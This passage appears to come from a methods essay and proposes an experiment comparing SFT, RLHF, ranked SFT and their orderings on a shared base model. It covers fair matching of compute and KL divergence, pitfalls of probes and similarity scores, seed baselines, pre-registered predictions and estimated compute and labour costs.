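The experiment needs one base model, one set of prompts, human-written answers to those prompts, and one reward model fitted to human choices. It also needs a short round of format training, because a base model may not answer questions at all. About 200 examples should be enough, but Gupta and colleagues found that even this little training can make a model follow misleading cues in chat format. All six arms should therefore start from the same format-trained checkpoint, so that they share this effect.

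| Arm | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | Human-written answers | None |
| SFT then RLHF | Human-written answers | PPO against the reward model |
| More SFT | Human-written answers | Further human-written answers, with as much compute as PPO |
| Ranked SFT | Human-written answers | The model's own answers that the reward model ranks best |
| RLHF only | PPO against the reward model | None |
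| RLHF then SFT | PPO against the reward model | Human-written answers |

Each useful pair of arms answers a different question:

| Contrast | Question |
|---|---|
| SFT then RLHF, against SFT only | What does the whole RLHF stage add? |
| SFT then RLHF, against more SFT | Would more imitation have done as well? |
| SFT then RLHF, against ranked SFT | Does reinforcement learning add anything to the reward model and the model's own answers? |
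| Ranked SFT, against more SFT | Are the model's own best answers better training data than people's? |
| RLHF only, against SFT only | How do the methods differ from the same start? |
| SFT then RLHF, against RLHF then SFT | Does the order matter? |

The reward model should stay the same throughout, and it should be trained on human comparisons of answers from both the format-trained checkpoint and the SFT model. If people compared only SFT answers, the reward model would probably score the RLHF-only arm's early answers less reliably. New human comparisons of each arm's final answers would show whether the reward model had become less accurate for some arms than for others.

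The more-SFT arm also needs new human labour, which InstructGPT's SFT model did not get. People should spend as many hours writing new training examples for this arm as they spend choosing between answers for the RLHF arm.

### How to build the ranked-SFT arm

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports the closest existing test of reinforcement learning against ranked SFT. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on counting puzzles, such as filtering a range of integers and taking the median of what remains. One group of models used GRPO, and the other used rejection fine-tuning, which sampled 192 answers per prompt from the base model and trained on the correct ones. Both groups had the same prompts and answer checker, with three random seeds each.

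GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher than rejection fine-tuning on new puzzles of the same kind, depending on the prompt set. Rejection fine-tuning hardly improved on the base model when each model gave its most likely answer. Three rounds of rejection fine-tuning, with new samples from the latest model before the second and third, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap on one prompt set.

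The remaining gap doesn't show that GRPO's objective is better, because GRPO also drew new samples 300 times, learned from wrong answers as well as right ones, and on that prompt set used more samples and a higher learning rate. Chaudhry cites two earlier studies in which fine-tuning on filtered answers came close to GRPO when each iteration of fine-tuning sampled answers from the current model. The ranked-SFT arm should therefore draw new samples as often as PPO does.

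A fair comparison should also keep the same number of answers for each prompt. Chaudhry kept every correct answer, so easy puzzles dominated the training data. On the mixed set, hard puzzles made up about a third of the prompts but only 595 of the 7,961 answers. GRPO's advantage was largest on hard puzzles, so a more balanced selection might have narrowed the gap. Keeping the best answer to every prompt, as in best-of-N sampling, avoids this imbalance.

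If PPO still beats ranked SFT under these conditions, one more arm could test why. It would use PPO's samples and rewards but skip every update that lowers an answer's probability. If that arm did no better than ranked SFT, PPO's advantage would probably come from learning from bad answers.

### Can RLHF start without SFT?

The RLHF-only arm is the least proven part of the design, but Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) give some reason to think it can work. In *RLSR*, they ran reinforcement learning directly on Llama and Qwen base models, using 100,000 prompts from an instruction dataset. They rewarded each answer for its similarity in meaning to the dataset's answer, as measured by a separate model that turns texts into vectors.

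Using the same reference answers for both SFT and reinforcement learning is a useful way to separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. In one such comparison, Qwen2.5-7B trained on one dataset had an AlpacaEval win rate of 21.0% after SFT, 26.3% after reinforcement learning and 30.7% after SFT followed by reinforcement learning. But the reward did not come from human preferences, reinforcement learning used more compute, and SFT's learning rate was 10 times as high for that model. The two methods also ran in different software, because the SFT module in the first package was unstable.

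Rewards that ignore quality would make good controls for the RLHF-only arm. One of Chaudhry's controls used GRPO to reward any answer that stated a final result within the length limit, even if the result was wrong. The share of correct answers in random samples rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, while accuracy on the model's most likely answer fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. A large improvement in sampled answers can therefore come from learning to finish in the right format.

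### Why the arms cannot match on everything

The more-SFT arm matches PPO on compute, so it has to train on about 3.3 times as many tokens. Methods matched on one measure can still differ widely on others, as rejection fine-tuning and GRPO do in Chaudhry's budgets. On easy prompts, both methods sampled 19,200 answers, but rejection fine-tuning trained on 47.2 million tokens in 6,920 steps, while GRPO trained on 12.4 million in 300. On mixed prompts, rejection fine-tuning trained on fewer tokens than GRPO, 15.9 million against 23.0 million, but still took more than six times as many steps.

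KL divergence and behaviour are harder to match because they are results of training. A researcher can stop a run when its KL divergence reaches 5, but cannot also choose how many tokens it has used by then. Changing the learning rate or the KL penalty may help match a second quantity, but it also changes the method. And if two models had the same behaviour at the same compute and the same divergence, little difference in efficiency would be left to explain.

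Even "the same KL divergence" can mean several things. In the earlier two-answer example, the reference model gave answer B 20% of the time. If a new model always gives B, the divergence is 1.61 when averaged over the new model's answers but infinite when averaged over the reference model's, because the new model never gives A. RLHF's penalty uses the first average, while the theory of forgetting behind RL's Razor uses the second. Divergence over a whole answer also tends to grow with the answer's length, so researchers should report it per token as well.

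One method can look gentler than it is if the comparison doesn't match the size of the change. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT and DPO on data built from the same pairs of answers. They trained some models to be more repetitive or sycophantic and others to be less so. They found the part of each model's activations that varied with the behaviour and measured how much it overlapped with the base model's. The average overlap was 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after SFT, on a scale where 1 means no change.

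They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the representation of a behaviour, while reward optimisation mostly changes how the model uses it. But when the behaviour was repetition, SFT ran for 100 or 600 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and DPO for 60 steps at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, a rough guide to how far the weights can move, was 33 to 200 times larger for SFT.

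DPO also changed behaviour much less in the sycophancy tests. On one behaviour score, the DPO models trained in opposite directions finished at 0.37 and 0.34, while the SFT models finished at 0.89 and 0.44. A method that barely changes a behaviour would probably leave the model's representation of it mostly intact. The comparison also used DPO, so it doesn't show what PPO would do.

### Comparing whole training curves

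A fair comparison would measure the methods throughout training, not just at the end. Researchers would save perhaps 20 checkpoints from each run, closely spaced at first and further apart later. They could then plot human ratings, losses on other tasks and diversity against tokens, compute and KL divergence.

Suppose that SFT followed by RLHF gains 6 points at a KL divergence of 2 and 8 points at 10, while more SFT gains 4 and 9 points at the same divergences. Comparing early checkpoints would favour RLHF, but comparing late ones would favour SFT. Curves of gain against KL divergence would show both that RLHF gains more from a small change and that SFT eventually overtakes it.

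For the representation tests, researchers can pick checkpoints with the same behaviour from two arms. Otherwise, they might mistake a large difference in behaviour for a difference between methods.

The search for good settings also has to be fair. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for each rejection fine-tuning arm but used a single published recipe for GRPO. This made sense because the aim was to make sure GRPO wasn't being compared with a badly tuned alternative. A comparison that isn't testing the advantage of one particular method should give every arm the same number of trial runs and choose checkpoints by the same rule on a separate set of prompts.

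A fair comparison would give each method a length limit that few of its answers reach. Chaudhry counted an answer as wrong if it reached 4,352 tokens. The models trained with GRPO wrote longer answers, and on harder puzzles 20% to 55% of those answers reached the limit, so Chaudhry drew no conclusion from those scores. A fair comparison would also report human raters' preferences separately for answers of similar length.

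### The same texts for every model

The representation tests should begin by running both models on the same fixed texts, because a model's activations depend on its input. If activations were instead recorded while each model generated its own answer, and the RLHF model's answers were longer, the activations would differ even if the models processed every text identically.

Saha and colleagues used this approach in their study of RLVR. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 competition problems and found points where the solutions diverged. At each point, every model assigned probabilities to the same two continuations. In nearly every case, the RLVR models favored one continuation over the other more strongly than models trained by imitation did.

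Fixed texts can show which of two continuations a model is more likely to write, but the model might almost never write either one. Saha and colleagues therefore also sampled from each model at selected points, and again found less variety after RLVR.

Researchers should present the prompts both in plain text and in the chat template, since every arm will have learned the template. They should also score each model both by the probabilities it assigns to the option letters and by the answer it writes. Gupta and colleagues read each model's choice from the letter probabilities. For the tuned models they checked, this matched the written answer on 94% to 100% of prompts, but it matched less often for base models in plain text.

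### How probes and similarity scores mislead

A probe can transfer from one model to another simply because the models are related. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to the activations of Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the model had properly corrected its own factual errors, then used the probes' scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The same probes could also score the trained model's answers, which the paper attributes to the two models' shared starting point. All six arms would also share a starting point, so successful transfer between them would be weak evidence that a training method had preserved anything in particular.

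The labels can also be wrong. Prasad and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label the training examples, so their probes could have learned some of its mistakes. A useful check is to fit a second probe to shuffled labels. If it does nearly as well as the first on new examples, something is wrong with the test.

Like a probe, an attention pattern doesn't show what information a model uses. Gupta and colleagues found heads that attended strongly to the letter of the option a user had suggested. But that letter also appears in the list of options, and a head may attend to it because the model is already about to choose that option. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the attention measurement as descriptive and base their causal claims on interventions.

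Similarity scores have a different problem, which is that unrelated representations rarely score zero. The overlap score in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* is

$$S = \frac{1}{r}\,\big\|U_a^\top U_b\big\|_F^2$$

Here $U_a$ and $U_b$ each contain $r$ perpendicular directions of length 1, one set from each model, and $S$ is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two sets. In a space of $D$ dimensions, two random sets have an average overlap of $r/D$. The repetition tests used 26 selected coordinates, and in the Llama base model nine directions captured 90% of the variation, so two random sets of that size would have an average overlap of $9/26$, or about 0.35.

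The researchers also compared 23 models using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two models that correlate most strongly. The best pair of directions had an average correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 when the researchers used coordinates linked to sycophancy, and 0.32 to 0.37 when they used random coordinates. Without the random control, a correlation of 0.35 could look like weak evidence of a shared representation.

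How researchers choose coordinates can also create a difference. Wang, Yang and colleagues chose theirs with a classifier that favours features on larger scales, and did not first put the features on a common scale. If training makes some activations larger, the classifier may choose different coordinates even when the information in them is the same.

The amount a layer's weights change is also a poor guide to how much that layer matters. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 SFT models from 12 base models. SFT changed the upper layers most, but the size of the change in the middle layers best predicted improved performance. Comparing where two methods changed the weights could therefore draw attention to the wrong layers.

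### Seeds and interventions

Two runs of the same method also differ by chance, since the random seed affects the order of the data and the answers the model samples. In Chaudhry's study, three GRPO runs on the easy prompts scored between 70.0% and 77.7%. Re-evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points, which is more than some published differences between methods.

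Each arm should have at least five seeds, with a separate set of samples for each seed. Chaudhry's three rejection fine-tuning runs all used the same set of base-model answers, so the spread between them does not include the variation from drawing a different set.

Seeds also provide the right baseline for representations. Let $d$ be any measure of distance between two models, and let $P_i$ and $Q_i$ be the PPO and ranked-SFT models with seed $i$. The difference due to the method is

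$$\Delta = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \ne j} d(P_i, Q_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{i \ne j} d(P_i, P_j) + \operatorname*{mean}_{i \ne j} d(Q_i, Q_j)\Big]$$

Differences between training methods should be compared with differences between models trained by the same method. If PPO and ranked-SFT models are 0.30 apart on average, but two PPO models are 0.28 apart and two ranked-SFT models are 0.26 apart, the method accounts for only 0.03 of the distance. Probe transfer needs the same baseline. A probe that loses four points of accuracy when it moves from an SFT model to an RLHF model is unremarkable if it also loses three when it moves to another SFT model.

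Activation patching between arms can then test whether a difference affects behaviour. If it does, copying activations between a PPO model and a ranked-SFT model, in either direction, should make the receiving model behave more like the source. Patching randomly chosen layers would serve as a control.

A fair comparison also needs a measure of what the intervention damages. Gupta and colleagues took the average difference between an SFT model's activations and the base model's at one early layer, then added it to the base model. The altered base model chose the cued option on 87% of test prompts, compared with 78% for the SFT model. Adding a random direction did not increase caving. But the altered model answered only 40% of questions correctly without a cue, compared with 79% for the SFT model, so the intervention reproduced the caving without most of the benefits of SFT.

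### Predictions to fix in advance

Researchers should write down what each result would mean before they train anything. Chaudhry did this and predicted that choosing prompts of intermediate difficulty would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but it recovered none. Because the prediction was already on record, Chaudhry could not easily present the result as expected.

Chaudhry counted a difference only if it was more than twice the typical spread between seeds and had the same sign on harder problems. That rule is a reasonable starting point, but for this experiment the difference should also hold over most of the training curve.

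If SFT followed by RLHF beat ranked SFT at equal compute and equal KL divergence, even with equally fresh samples, the training objective would be the best explanation. The case would be stronger if, at the same level of behaviour, the two methods' representations differed by more than those of models trained with the same method but different seeds, and if swapping activations between the two models transferred the behaviour.

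If ranked SFT matched RLHF and both beat more SFT, the best explanation for the gain would be the data, meaning the model's own answers and the preferences used to select them. Harada and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that SFT generally worked better on text that the base model could already predict easily, which is true of a model's own answers. If more SFT also matched RLHF, extra training or extra human writing would be enough to explain the gain. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) similarly argues that many of SFT's reported weaknesses come from narrow training data and not from its loss.

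If SFT then RLHF produced a very different model from RLHF then SFT, with the same written answers and reward model, order would be the best explanation. The last stage might have the most influence. In that case, each method would look dominant when it came second, and the two models trained with only one method would differ less than the two trained with both. The result would still need careful interpretation, because PPO's penalty would keep the model close to a different reference model in each order.

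More than one of these explanations can be true. The data might account for most of RLHF's higher ratings and the objective for most of its loss of diversity, so each outcome needs its own prediction. A difference no larger than the variation between seeds should count as inconclusive, unless the experiment had enough seeds to rule out a difference large enough to matter.

### What it would cost for an 8B model

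The figures below are calculated from the following assumptions, not measured. There are 30,000 prompts, about as many as in InstructGPT's PPO stage, and a prompt and its answer together average 600 tokens. SFT makes two passes over the human-written answers. PPO and ranked SFT each sample eight answers per prompt, and people choose the better answer in 60,000 pairs to train an 8B reward model.

SFT takes $6N$ operations per token and PPO takes $20N$, where $N$ is 8 billion. Assume a GPU sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in training and scoring, but only a tenth of that when it generates answers one token at a time.

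| Training run | Tokens (millions) | Operations ($10^{18}$) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 72 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| SFT only | 36 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| RLHF after SFT | 144 | 23.0 | 30.4 |
| More SFT | 480 | 23.0 | 16.0 |
| Ranked SFT | 144 sampled, 18 trained on | 5.5 | 18.2 |
| RLHF only | 144 | 23.0 | 30.4 |
| SFT after RLHF | 36 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| **One seed** | | **81.5** | **99.8** |

Additional SFT with the same number of operations as PPO takes about half the GPU-hours, because the model doesn't generate answers during SFT. "Equal compute" can therefore mean equal operations or equal GPU-hours.

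Five seeds would take about 500 GPU-hours, and trying five learning rates on one seed would take about 500 more. Tripling that total to allow for evaluation, representation tests and failed runs gives 3,000 GPU-hours, or $6,000 at $2 an hour. Chaudhry's whole study took 252.7 GPU-hours with a 4B model and small sets of added weights, so the estimate is plausible, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

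Human labour would cost much more. If choosing between two answers takes three minutes, the 60,000 choices take 3,000 hours. At 15 minutes per answer, people could write 12,000 new answers for the more-SFT arm in the same time, on top of the original 30,000. Writing all 42,000 takes 10,500 hours. At $20 an hour, the writing and the choices together cost $270,000, not including the cost of judging the finished models.

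Repeating the comparison on a second base model would be a good use of money, since Harada and colleagues found that a dataset's effect can vary considerably from one model to another. This would roughly double the compute but could reuse the prompts and the written answers.

Summaries would be the cheapest place to start, because Kirk and colleagues' data already include more human-written summaries and human choices between summaries than this design needs. That would remove most of the labelling cost, but researchers would still need to divide the posts so that the more-SFT arm had new summaries to learn from, and pay people to judge the results. Any findings would apply only to short summaries, so longer conversations would need a separate test.
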